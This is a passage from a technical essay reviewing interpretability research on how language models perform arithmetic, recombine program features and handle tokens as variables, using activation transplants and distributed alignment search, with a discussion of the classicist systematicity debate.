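An overlap count involves no such prediction. A component that does unrelated work in two tasks raises the count but would make a transplant fail. Interventions can mislead too. In Merullo and colleagues' repair of the colour task, the researchers supplied part of the answer. In Naganna and colleagues' repairs of failed calculations, the copied activity may already have contained the answer. A transplant is most informative when it is expected to produce an answer that neither input would give by itself. Suppose a researcher copies a state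 from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, and the model answers "February". That is not the answer to 6 + 8, so the state cannot simply have carried a finished answer across.

### Finding the state to move

In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) call this kind of transplant an interchange intervention. They first propose an algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as a sum. They then choose two inputs and work out the algorithm's answer for the first when the variable is set to its value from the second. Finally, they make the corresponding change inside the network and check whether its answer matches the algorithm's. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the two answers match.

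The difficulty is that a variable rarely has neurons of its own. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that decides whether two statements, A and B, are both true. Each statement counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, and the network has two neurons:

first neuron = 0.94 × A − 0.34 × B

second neuron = 0.34 × A + 0.94 × B

The network answers "true" if the values of the two neurons add up to more than 1.8. When only B is true, the values are −0.34 and 0.94, which is too little. When both A and B are true, they are 0.60 and 1.28, which is just enough. Suppose a researcher wants to move only the value of A from the second case into the first, so that both statements count as true. Copying the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still answers "false". Copying the second gives −0.34 + 1.28 = 0.94, which is also too little. Both attempts fail because each neuron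 mixes A with B.

The direction (0.94, 0.34) does hold A. Multiplying the two neurons by these numbers and adding the products gives exactly A, and B cancels out. The researcher can therefore change the activity along this direction and leave the rest alone:

new state = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

h_o is the state on the original input, h_c is the state on the input that supplies the replacement, and R is a set of perpendicular directions. Rᵀ measures how much of each direction a state contains, and R turns those amounts back into a state. In the example, the amount must rise from 0 to 1, so the formula adds (0.94, 0.34) to (−0.34, 0.94). The result is (0.60, 1.28), and the network answers "true". Recovering a name from one of Smolensky's grids works in much the same way.

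Nobody could find such directions by eye among the thousands of numbers in a language model, so distributed alignment search finds them by training. It leaves the network unchanged and adjusts R until transplants along its directions produce the answers that the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues tried it on a small network that received two pairs of objects and had to decide whether both pairs matched or both differed. The search found directions for the two comparisons with 100% accuracy. The best groups of whole neurons found by direct search reached 60%, compared with 50% for chance.

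High accuracy does not always show what a state represents. Geiger and colleagues also studied a language model that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, as "a man is in a car" follows from "a man is in a taxi". They found a state that seemed to perfectly represent the relation between the two words that differ, such as "taxi" and "car". A second search showed that this state consisted almost entirely of separate representations of the two words, so the model had not yet worked out the relation at that point. The representation of "same" in the network that compared objects could not be broken down this way.

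### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, applied distributed alignment search to Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and the 24-hour clock, and plain addition problems with numbers up to 100.

Feucht and colleagues found that, to work out which month is six months after August, Llama treats August as 8, calculates 6 + 8 = 14, and then converts 14 into February. Earlier work had found that language models represent the months in a circle, so Llama might instead have started at August and moved six steps round.

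They first searched the model's internal state at the last position of the question for the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. Just before the MLP block of layer 18, swapping the starting month between questions gave the predicted result in 93% of test pairs, and swapping the number to add did so in about 98%. For example, moving the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should give December. Just after the block, swapping the starting month mostly failed, but swapping the answer worked in 85% of pairs. The block therefore seems to combine the two inputs. Separate searches pointed to the same block for weekdays, hours and plain addition, although the two numbers in an addition were harder to swap separately.

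Feucht and colleagues then copied the state for "6 + 8 =" into month questions, using the directions they had found for the answers to each task. If the two tasks share a way of representing sums, the model should now answer every question with February. After transplants like this, the model gave the predicted month about as often as it normally gets month questions right. For weekdays and hours, it gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time.

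In the other direction, a state from "six months after August" should make the model answer an addition problem with 14. These transplants produced the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114, as correct. They never made the model answer with a month. Questions with the same answer but different sums had different effects. For example, sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but the transplants produced 3 in one case and 15 in the other. The state must therefore contain the sum, not just the month.

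The model's mistakes support this. It often fails on "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30 and the answer is June. When Feucht and colleagues took states from month questions that the model had answered wrongly, 63% of the transplants still produced the right sum, about the same rate as for month questions in general. This suggests that most of the mistakes arise when the model converts the sum into a month. The model answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% when it was higher. If it were moving round a circle, there would be no obvious reason for the step from December to January to be harder than any other.

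The weekday results fit the predictions less well. Transplanting internal states from weekday questions into addition problems gave sums that were 4 too high, as if Monday were day 5. A related experiment worked best with Saturday as day 0. Feucht and colleagues adjusted their predictions to fit these results and say they do not understand how the model numbers the days. The constant shift is a small adjustment, but they made it after seeing the results, so the weekday evidence is weaker than the evidence from the February prediction.

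These results are evidence against the model having a separate set of parts for each task, and against a version of the middle scheme in which "14 as a sum of months" and "14 as the answer to an addition" are different pieces, because a transplant between them would then fail.

### How 28 neurons fix a sum

To find out how the block adds, Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons whose output lay largely along the directions they had found for the answers to addition problems. They chose 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in the block. Using the same cutoff, they found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, all but one of which were among the 28.

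They then ablated the 28 neurons and, separately, all the other neurons in the block. The table gives the model's accuracy on questions that add no more than one full cycle.

| Task | Whole model | 28 neurons off | All other neurons in the block off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

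These neurons account for most of the block's contribution to all four tasks. They don't add by themselves, since every other layer was still working in both tests. Without them, the model still answered half of the questions about hours correctly, so it must have other ways to reach some answers. Removing the neurons did similar damage when Feucht and colleagues reworded the questions, for example by asking in which month a pregnant woman would give birth, though the model was poor at some of the new wordings even with the neurons intact.

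The neurons fall into groups whose responses to the sum repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. Each group works like a clock with that many hours, and the position of the hand represents the sum. On the 10-hour clock, 14 and 24 are both at 4. Each neuron in a group pushes the hand in its own fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the two numbers being added. The combined push of the six neurons with a period of 5 points roughly to the correct position on the 5-hour clock.

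No single clock identifies a sum well. The table shows how far apart the hand would be for 14 and for four other numbers.

| Period | 14 and 15 | 14 and 19 | 14 and 24 | 14 and 114 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 72° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 10 | 36° | 180° | 0° | 0° |
| 20 | 18° | 90° | 180° | 0° |
| 50 | 7.2° | 36° | 72° | 0° |
| 100 | 3.6° | 18° | 36° | 0° |

Each number from 0 to 99 has its own position on the 100-hour clock, but 14 and 15 are almost in the same place. They are on opposite sides of the two-hour clock, though 14 and 24 share a position there. Together, the clocks separate 14 clearly from every other number below 100. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only the two neurons with a period of 2, the model's predictions separated odd from even sums less clearly, and probability moved to the neighbouring answers. The last column may also explain why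 some transplants gave 114 instead of 14. Every period divides 100, so 14 and 114 are in the same position on all six clocks.

Feucht and colleagues also set the clocks directly. "Four months after March" corresponds to 3 + 4 = 7, so setting the clocks to 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average this worked for months, weekdays and hours, even though the directions used to set them came only from addition problems. But they had to make the change ten times as strong as the model's own activity, and it hardly worked on some questions, so these neurons may be only part of the mechanism.

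Here, the same few neurons set all ten positions in a cycle with a period of 10, and they do it in the same way whether the 8 comes from a numeral, a month or an hour. In a bag of heuristics, by contrast, a rule for results ending in 8 could exist without one for results ending in 7. The mechanism still resembles a bag of heuristics in one respect, because Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in a closely related model that respond to results ending in 8, which is also a pattern with a period of 10.

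The procedure is still less general than the school method, because the clocks cannot fully represent a sum above 100 unless another part of the model supplies the hundreds. In Shea's terms, the step is content-specific because it works only on numbers, though it does not depend on what the numbers count. It seems fairer to describe the procedure as general with a limited range than as a set of orderly heuristics. The remaining steps are less well understood. Feucht and colleagues did not examine how the model turns 14 into February, and the model is poor at the equivalent problem in symbols, finding the remainder when the sum is divided by 12. They also did not test other models or questions that require subtraction, such as "four months before July".

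### Transplants between circuits with little overlap

Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, report results that seem to support the opposite conclusion. In a small study, they had Qwen2.5-7B move one or two steps forwards or backwards in seven kinds of ordered list that wrap round, including months, weekdays, musical notes and the letters of the alphabet. For each list, they trained a separate search to find a small set of neurons in one MLP block that preserved most of the model's preference for the right answer. The sets for different lists had a median overlap index of only 0.122.

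They then tested whether activity from one task could repair another. In a question about months, for example, they switched off the neurons from the weekday circuit, then gave those neurons the activity they had in a weekday question that started from about the same point in the cycle. The measure was

restoration = (lead after the transplant − lead after ablation) / (normal lead − lead after ablation)

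where the lead is the gap between the logit of the right answer and that of its closest rival. If the lead falls from 4 to 2 and the transplant brings it back to 3.5, restoration is 0.75.

Transferred activity restored 0.65 more of the lost lead when both questions used the same step, such as two forward, than when their steps differed. Desai and Pendharkar conclude that circuits that share few neurons can still be compatible when they perform the same operation.

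This does not contradict the findings about Llama. The transplant puts weekday activity back into the weekday neurons, not the month neurons, while the model answers a question about months. It can repair the answer only if those neurons also matter for months, even though the search for the month circuit left most of them out. The tasks therefore probably share more than the index of 0.122 suggests. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that repeated searches for a single task can produce rather different circuits. And 0.122 may not be low, because random circuits would overlap that much only if each contained about 22% of the neurons in the block, and these circuits were meant to be sparse.

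The two studies also selected neurons differently. Feucht and colleagues kept every neuron that wrote strongly enough to the directions for the sum, whereas Desai and Pendharkar kept the smallest set that was good enough, which discards redundant neurons. The models and questions also differed. Moving one or two steps along a list might not require addition, and Llama passed too few of their preliminary checks for a proper comparison.

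Some details make the repair hard to interpret. Only three of the seven circuits still met the standard on new prompts. Changing the step also changes where the answer falls in the cycle, so the activity could have carried the answer's approximate position rather than the operation. A finer measure of similarity between two circuits' operations had almost no correlation (0.03) with how well transplants between them worked. The study is best read as weak evidence for a shared operation and a warning against inferring separate mechanisms from low overlap.

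### Recombining the parts of a program

Arithmetic involves only one kind of intermediate result, but a program has several features that can vary independently, including what it calculates and which programming language it is in. Programs are therefore closer than arithmetic to the combinations in "John loves Mary". *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (Christensen, Ray and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models represent a program's features separately.

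Christensen and colleagues first needed an internal state to edit. They ended every prompt with the same formatting instruction. Once a model had read the whole prompt, they blocked its access to the task description, so it had to rely on whatever it had stored at the positions of that final instruction. The best coding models among the 26 they tried could still write many of the programs. The researchers then worked with two Gemma 4 models, Qwen3.6-27B and RWKV-7, which carries a running state forward instead of accessing earlier text directly.

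Their hypothesis was that the stored state is roughly a sum:

state ≈ common part + function + language + strategy

The function is what the program calculates, and the strategy is whether it uses a loop or calls itself repeatedly. If this is right, the difference between "multiply the digits" and "add the digits" should be the same in every programming language. To turn a request for a digit sum in Rust into one for a digit product, they calculated

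edit = average over languages other than Rust of (state for digit product − state for digit sum)

and added the edit to the state for the Rust prompt. The logic is the same as in the old example of subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman". The test was whether the model then wrote a Rust program that multiplied digits correctly on six inputs.

Edits from other languages generally had most of the effect of edits from Rust prompts. The middle scheme predicts that they would fail, because if the model had one piece for "digit product in Rust" and another for "digit product in Java", an edit from Java and other languages would contain nothing that Rust could use. When a prompt named neither a function nor a language, adding a separate edit for each often produced the intended program. Setting function, language and strategy at once was much harder.

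The same edits had no comparable effect in Pythia-6.9B, an older model with little training on code. As a control, this result shows that the edits do not work in every language model. It is weaker evidence on whether Pythia has reusable parts, because a model that is poor at programming would probably fail whichever edit it received.

The experiment covered only four functions, all simple calculations on the digits of a number, and the prompts for different languages described them in the same words. One might suspect that the state just stores the wording. To test a related possibility, Christensen and colleagues showed the models a complete program without describing it, and moved the resulting state into a prompt with no example and usually a different programming language. Among programs that a model could write without looking back at the example, 93% to 100% of these transplants worked,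 depending on the model. Even when the language stayed the same, the Gemma and Qwen models almost never reproduced the example exactly, so they had not stored a copy of it. (RWKV-7 usually did reproduce it.)

The parts are not perfectly separate. When the researchers took the internal state for the strategy of using a loop from Haskell prompts and added it to a Java prompt, one model wrote correct Java, but the style was closer to Haskell than when they simply asked for a loop. In another test, an invented function added up a number's digits and then added the number of digits. States from single examples usually transferred this function correctly. But when the researchers averaged the states from several languages, the larger Gemma model left out the extra step and wrote a plain digit sum in all ten languages. Only the familiar part of the function seems to have had a common form across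 languages. For familiar functions, the parts still seem compositional in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense.

A failed transplant is harder to interpret than a successful one. The same edits largely failed in Mistral-Small-3.2, but this model also became much worse at programming when it could not access the description. Christensen and colleagues point out that the model may have reusable representations somewhere else.

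### A small network with and without a reusable state

To see where such states might come from, Christensen and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial data that combined three "functions" with eight "languages". The function determined the pattern of symbols. In one, every third symbol was usually the sum of the previous two, with 3 subtracted if the sum was 3 or more. The language determined how the symbols were written, usually with tokens common to all the languages and otherwise with tokens specific to that language. The networks received only the tokens and learned to predict the next one.

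The researchers trained two network designs, each from three random starting points. One could attend only to the current token and the seven before it, and the other had no such limit. Both came close to the best possible predictions, with an average excess loss of about 0.0008 each. But when they added separate edits for function and language to a prompt that specified neither, the short-window design passed 99% of the tests and the other passed only 9%.

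The network with the short window can use early information only if it passes it forward, so it benefits from building a compact state that later positions can use. The other network can look back at the original tokens. When the researchers blocked its access to the description, it passed only 8% of the tests, even with the right prompt and no edit. The 9% result therefore shows that it did not keep a reusable state where they edited, though it may have had one elsewhere.

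The comparison still matters for the idea that training could explain systematicity, because two networks can learn the same data equally well but store what they learned in very different ways. A network that predicts well therefore does not necessarily have a reusable state at any given place. The architecture may matter more than the simple argument from limited capacity implies, although the networks also differed in their number of layers.

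### Whether a search can find an algorithm that is not there

Researchers who use distributed alignment search choose an algorithm first and then look for it in the network, an order that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where". The danger is that they will find whatever algorithm they look for. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, this always happens if the search is flexible enough.

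Distributed alignment search normally uses a linear mapping, so it looks only for directions. Sutter and colleagues allow any reversible mapping between the network's states and the algorithm's variables. They assume, among other things, that different inputs always lead to different states and that every possible answer can be reached from each layer. A sufficiently complicated mapping could then identify the input from the state, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and produce a state that makes the network give that answer. Almost any network could then appear to implement the algorithm, because the mapping itself would be carrying it out.

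Their experiments show that this is a practical problem too. Using flexible mappings, they looked for a simple algorithm for identifying indirect objects in untrained Pythia models, which had random weights and could not do the task. The interchange intervention accuracy was 100%, so by that measure alone, an untrained network would count as running the algorithm.

Linear mappings did much better as a test. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, they came close to perfect accuracy only after the model was fully trained, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own. But they sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, which suggests that the mapping had learned part of the task. Geiger and colleagues had noticed something similar. Their linear search could not beat chance in a small random network, but it could when they made the network's layers far larger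 than its input. Llama's residual stream, with 4,096 dimensions, is also very large for a question about two small numbers.

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear searches can also find false pathways, which imitate the variable the researchers expected by linking unrelated features. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The risk grew as the linear mappings became more flexible. But without flexible mappings, researchers may miss variables that a model represents non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of such a variable in a large pre-trained language model, but Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that models encode some concepts this way.

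The evidence about months rests on more than linearity. Feucht and colleagues allowed at most 16 directions for each variable, and trained their searches on swaps between two month questions or between two additions. This training never rewarded the model for answering "February" after a transplant from "6 + 8 =". If a mapping had only learned to imitate each task, there would be no reason to expect it to work between them. Sutter and colleagues found that a mapping for indirect objects failed on names not in its training data, and transfer to another task is an even harder test. Their objection therefore applies more strongly to the high accuracies within a single task than to the transplants between tasks.

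The theorem has even less bearing on the other two studies. Desai and Pendharkar copied the activity of whole neurons, and Christensen and colleagues added differences between averages. Neither trained a mapping to make the transplants succeed, so no mapping could have learned the task. Their results depend more on which neurons, positions and models they chose.

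## Whether models handle tokens as variables

Llama's addition neurons perform the same computation for months, weekdays and hours, but only on numbers. A classical symbol system needs more general rules. For example, it can infer "A" from "A and B" for any two sentences because "A" and "B" are variables, slots that the system processes in the same way whatever they hold. To look for such variables in language models, researchers use tasks with arbitrary words, so that knowledge about a particular word doesn't help.

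### From tokens to roles and back

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used a task that psychologists had given to seven-month-old infants. Each prompt contains two sequences of random tokens, such as "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", followed by an unfinished third, "ks ixe". The first two have the form ABA, so the correct continuation is "ks". If they had the form ABB, it would be "ixe". Llama-3.1 70B gets 95% of these problems right.

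Yang and colleagues propose that the model does this in three steps, each carried out by a different kind of attention head:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, compare the third item of each example with the two before it. When they find the match, they copy its place in the example and not the token itself. "Iac" and "ptest" both get the label "same as the first item", which is role A.
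2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They collect the roles of the third items in the examples and predict that the next item will also have role A.
3. Retrieval heads, in the later layers, find the item with role A in the unfinished example and copy the token, "ks".

The predicted role is a pointer, because it specifies where the answer is without specifying what it is.

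The main test of this proposal was a form of patching called causal mediation. Yang and colleagues built a second prompt from the same tokens, with the examples "ilege iac iac" and "yi ptest ptest" and the unfinished "ixe ks". This prompt has the form ABB, but the right answer is still "ks", and the third item of each example is the same token as before. Only its role has changed. They copied the activity at those third items from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If the activity carries roles, the model should now treat "ks ixe" as the start of an ABB pattern and answer "ixe", which is not the right answer to either prompt. If it carries only tokens, nothing should change. They scored each head by how far this moved the answer:

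score = (logit of "ixe" − logit of "ks") after patching − (the same difference before patching)

The heads that passed the test at the third items were mostly in the early layers, while patching at the end of the prompt picked out heads in the middle layers. To find retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped the last two tokens, so that only the token to be copied changed. This picked out heads in later layers. Switching off the highest-scoring heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Switching off the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers had a comparable effect only when almost all the heads in the model were off.

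Attention patterns were a second test and largely fitted the proposal. At the third item of an example, symbol abstraction heads attended to the first item under ABA and to the second under ABB. Symbolic induction heads attended from the end of the prompt to the third items. Retrieval heads attended to whichever item of the unfinished example was the answer.

In the third test, Yang and colleagues compared the heads' outputs for many pairs of prompts to see what the outputs represent. Outputs that represent roles should be similar whenever the role is the same, even if the tokens differ, while outputs that represent tokens should be similar whenever the token is the same. The table gives the correlation between each prediction and the actual similarities.

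| Heads | Prediction for roles | Prediction for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The order is as expected, but the symbol abstraction heads do not ignore token identity altogether. Some directions in their output might still represent a variable perfectly, regardless of the token. To check, Yang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish role A from role B in the heads' outputs, then tested it on prompts made of entirely different tokens. It was 98.6% accurate for symbol abstraction heads and 98.1% for symbolic induction heads, so part of the output is nearly the same whatever the tokens are.

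A successful classifier does not show that later layers rely on that part. Wessel provides better evidence in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, which traces the same three stages in three families of models. Patches at the induction stage still worked when the two prompts had no tokens in common. Copying activity from prompts with more examples into prompts with fewer raised accuracy from 17% to 88% with one example and from 1% to 56% with none.

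The second step seems simpler than its name suggests. Yang and colleagues used longer patterns, such as AABA and ABCB, to test what determines where symbolic induction heads attend. The heads matched items more by their position within an example than by the role of the preceding item. They therefore seem to attend to the corresponding position in an earlier example and copy the role there, without working out a sequence of roles. This procedure is still general because it doesn't depend on the specific tokens.

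Yang and colleagues repeated the patching in 12 other models. All the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models had heads of all three kinds and were almost always right when given ten examples. The four GPT-2 models did badly and had few or no symbol abstraction heads, although some of their heads passed the test for symbolic induction. So passing that test is not enough to show that a head works with roles from an earlier stage.

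### Following a chain of assignments

Programs make heavier demands on variables, because the value of one variable can be another variable. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on short programs and followed how it learned to run them. A shortened example is:

a = 1, b = a, d = 2, e = d, c = b, f = e, #c:

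The last item is a query for the value of c. Since c is b, b is a, and a is 1, the answer is 1. The lines about d, e and f are distractors. The real programs had 16 assignments, and finding the answer took one to four steps.

The network learned in three phases. For the first 800 training steps, it had learned only to answer with a digit, and was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% because it learned to give the digit on the first line, or sometimes the second. This shortcut often works because long chains usually start near the top of a program. After step 14,000, accuracy began another steep rise and eventually exceeded 99.9%. Six training runs from different random starting points went through the same phases. The argument that training explains systematicity depends on this consistency.

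To find the final method, Wu and colleagues changed the digit at the start of a chain and patched the resulting activity into the original run, one position and layer at a time. If a patch changed the answer to the new digit, the network must have held the value at that position and layer. In the example, the 1 would move from the first line to the "a" in "b = a", then to the "b" in "c = b", then to the c in the question, and finally to the colon where the network answers. Most of this movement happened in layers 6 to 9. One attention head in layer 8 carried out both the second and third steps of a chain, so it does the same job for different variables at different points in a program.

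This works because the residual stream acts as an addressable memory. At the "a" in "b = a", the stream comes to hold both the name b and the value 1. When a later line mentions b, the network can find the position labelled b and copy the value from it. Wu and colleagues found ten directions that represented digits and 26 that represented variable names, then swapped one set at a time between programs. The answer changed as predicted in 92% of the digit swaps and 87% of the name swaps. The network can therefore combine a name with a different value, as a symbol system should.

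Another network, trained on data that left out 10% of the combinations of a variable and a number, did about as well as the original, which was trained on all of them. A network with a separate piece for each combination, such as "a is 3" or "a is 4", would have had no piece for the missing ones. The middle scheme for the language of 450 sentences works this way.

But the trained network still uses the early shortcut when the answer is on the first line. Its first layers send the digit directly to the end of the program instead of following the chain. The shortcut depends on the program's length. In programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines, accuracy fell sharply when the answer was on the first line but stayed high when it was further down. The network thus has both a general procedure and a narrow rule for the same task, and it uses the general procedure only where the rule would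 fail.

The network also handled chains of up to 13 steps, more than three times the longest in training, provided the answer was not on the first two lines. This result is less impressive if the programs had the usual 16 assignments, because a chain of 13 leaves room for only three distractors and therefore very few wrong digits. The network has 12 layers, so it could not complete 13 steps by passing a value along one line per layer, and it probably handles long chains some other way. It doesn't keep a table of every variable's current value, as an ordinary interpreter would. Linear probes for such a table recovered at most 31% of the values.

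### Training conditions that produce variables

Wu and colleagues studied only one kind of training data. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) varied both the data and the architecture. They trained networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns, with one example and one unfinished pattern in each prompt.

Their main measure was the flip rate. They averaged a network's activity at the third item of the example over many ABA prompts, and separately over many ABB prompts. To change the rule in a new ABA prompt, they subtracted the ABA average and added the ABB average. The flip rate is the share of prompts in which the network then gave the other rule's answer. A high rate means that the same change works whatever the tokens are, so the network must represent the rule separately from them.

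The flip rate rises with the variety of the training data. The table shows the extremes for a transformer the size of the smallest GPT-2.

| What varied | Least varied data | Most varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | Near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 or more |
| Share of tokens that only ever filled one role | Near 0% when all did | 98% when none did |
| Size of vocabulary | 0% with 50 tokens | Near 100% with 500 or more |
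| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with two | 95% with ten |

The networks trained on only 200 prompts failed on new prompts, so their low flip rate is unsurprising. The other networks with low flip rates did well on new prompts of the kind they had trained on, so good performance can come from a method that doesn't separate the rule from the tokens.

Li and Webb also tested networks on tokens that changed roles. In the most extreme case, half the tokens had appeared only as A during training and the other half only as B, and the test reversed these roles. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 failed, but networks with large vocabularies still succeeded. This test is close to Hadley's test of strong systematicity, which the middle scheme would fail.

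Architecture mattered much less. Li and Webb removed three features of transformers that might help with symbols, such as the separation between what an attention head uses to find information and what it copies. Flip rates remained at 90% to 100%. They reached 100% even in a plain network without attention, although it needed about twice as much training. In Christensen and colleagues' small networks, by contrast, the one with the short window built a reusable state and the other apparently did not. The two studies looked for different things, and a signal with only two settings, ABA or ABB, is probably easier for any network to form than a state that combines a function with a language.

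Capacity also had an effect. With a vocabulary of 50, the standard transformer needed about six and a half times as much training to develop a high flip rate as it did to solve the task. A much smaller, two-layer transformer already had a flip rate of 96% when it first solved the task. Li and Webb suggest that it was too small for the statistical method that the larger one used first. This directly supports the idea that limited capacity pushes a network towards general parts.

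The results both support and weaken Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument. As they would have expected, the same architecture produced a general representation under some conditions and none that Li and Webb could detect under others. But the conditions that produced it are ordinary ones that have nothing to do with symbols as such, and language models train on far more varied text than any of these networks did.

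Of the three kinds of head found in large models, the small transformers developed symbol abstraction heads but not symbolic induction or retrieval heads. They held the two tokens of the unfinished pattern in separate sets of directions, one for each role, and gradually rotated them so that the correct token ended up where the network forms its output. Large models may therefore need additional conditions, such as a greater variety of rules, to develop the other two kinds.

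### What happens when the list grows

A variable is useful only if the system can retrieve its value. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studies how language models do this with lists of facts. In its simplest example, the model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and has to answer what Tim loves. Earlier studies with two or three facts had found that models use position to retrieve the answer. In this example, the model would work out that Tim is in the fourth clause, then retrieve the item from that clause.

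Gur-Arieh and colleagues considered two further methods. In the lexical method, the model carries the name "Tim" forward and finds the clause that contains it. In the reflexive method, it carries a pointer that leads directly to "tea". Some questions require the reflexive method because attention only goes backwards. In "Tim loves tea", the model reads "Tim" first, so it can't add "tea" to what it has stored at "Tim". To answer "Who loves tea?", it can instead store a pointer to Tim at the word "tea".

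To tell the three methods apart, they used a second prompt in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the model's state at the end of this question into the question about Tim, just before the model retrieved its answer. Each method predicts a different answer after the copy.

| What the transplanted state carries | Predicted answer |
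|---|---|
| The position of the clause, which is second | Jam |
| The name in the question, Ann | Ale |
| A pointer to the answer, pie | Pie |
| Nothing the model uses | Tea |

All nine models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, used a mixture of mechanisms. In lists of 20 facts, position determined the answer near the beginning and the end but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from clauses close to the indicated position, as though the model had located that position only roughly. As the list grew from three facts to 20, position became less and less reliable in the middle.

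They could predict the models' behaviour well by adding the three signals together:

score of an item = broad peak around the indicated position + bonus if its clause contains the name + bonus if the pointer leads to it

This formula matched the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B gave to the possible answers with a score of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Using position alone gave a score of 0.44, worse than the 0.5 from treating every item as equally likely.

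Adding about 10,000 tokens of filler sentences between the facts weakened the lexical signal and almost eliminated positional information from the first half of the list, except for the first fact. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

The transplant exaggerates the disorder because it deliberately makes the three signals disagree. In an ordinary question they all lead to the same item, and when the researchers made two of them agree, the model consistently chose the item those two led to. One result supports the view that models use real pointers. When the transplanted pointer led to "cod", a word missing from the original list, the model did not answer "cod". When the researchers made the same transplant one layer later, after the model had retrieved its answer, it did answer "cod". The earlier state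 therefore contained a pointer to the answer rather than the answer itself.

### How a classicist might reply

Yang and colleagues conclude that neural networks can develop symbol processing without having it built in. They add that Fodor and Pylyshyn were right in one respect, since the networks seem to acquire abstract reasoning only by developing some form of symbol processing. On this view, the findings support the implementational account.

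A strict classicist would object that the role is not a real part of the representation, because Fodor and McLaughlin required the parts to be actually present whenever the whole is. The objection has less force here than it had against Smolensky's grids. A transformer has a separate stream for each token, so "ks" and "ixe" start out in separate sets of numbers. Within a stream, the name and the value are mixed together, but Wu and colleagues could change either one and get the answer that a symbol system would give. That seems to be enough for each to count as a cause.

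Whether the process is exact is a more serious matter. In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues wrote that the model probably carries out only an approximate version of the three steps. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, offers a reason to expect this. A head retrieves a weighted average of everything it attends to, and the weights come from the formula

weight of an item = e^(its matching score) / sum of e^(matching score) over all items

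No item's weight is exactly zero. Suppose the right item has a matching score 5 higher than each of the others. With two items, it gets 99% of the weight. With 20 items it gets 89%, and with 1,000 only 13%. A model can compensate by widening the gap in scores, whereas a computer's memory retrieves the contents of an address equally well however many addresses there are.

A system can have symbols even if its hardware is inexact. The voltages in a VAX computer vary, but its circuits restore them to one of two levels before errors build up. A language model does something similar when it selects a single token, and three overlapping signals make that selection more reliable than any one of them would. But nothing restores an item's position to an exact value in the middle of a long list, so the model may select a neighbouring item. The implementational account therefore fits short patterns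 well and long lists only approximately. The errors still don't fit a bag of heuristics, because they depend on an item's position rather than its identity. Yang and colleagues also point out that people reason better about some subjects than others, so human thought may not meet the strict standard either.

### Whether the heads do anything else

A sceptic could accept this but doubt that it matters outside pattern completion. The answer to an ABA or ABB problem is always one of the last two items, so the "role" might only indicate which one to copy. Merullo and colleagues had already found heads in GPT-2 that copy whichever word other heads direct them to.

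Yang and colleagues therefore tried two other tasks in Llama-3.1 70B. In one, the model had to change a letter string by the same rule as the examples, such as turning "i j k" into "i j l". In the other, it had to complete word pairs with synonyms or antonyms, as in "rich : poor, fearful : brave, energetic :". They found the same three stages in both tasks. The table shows how strongly the scores correlated across all the heads in the model.

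| Comparison | Symbol abstraction | Symbolic induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Next letter and previous letter | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 0.19 | −0.63 | 0.46 |
| ABA/ABB patterns and letter strings | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| ABA/ABB patterns and word pairs | 0.08 | 0.36 | −0.10 |
| Letter strings and word pairs | 0.08 | 0.34 | −0.05 |

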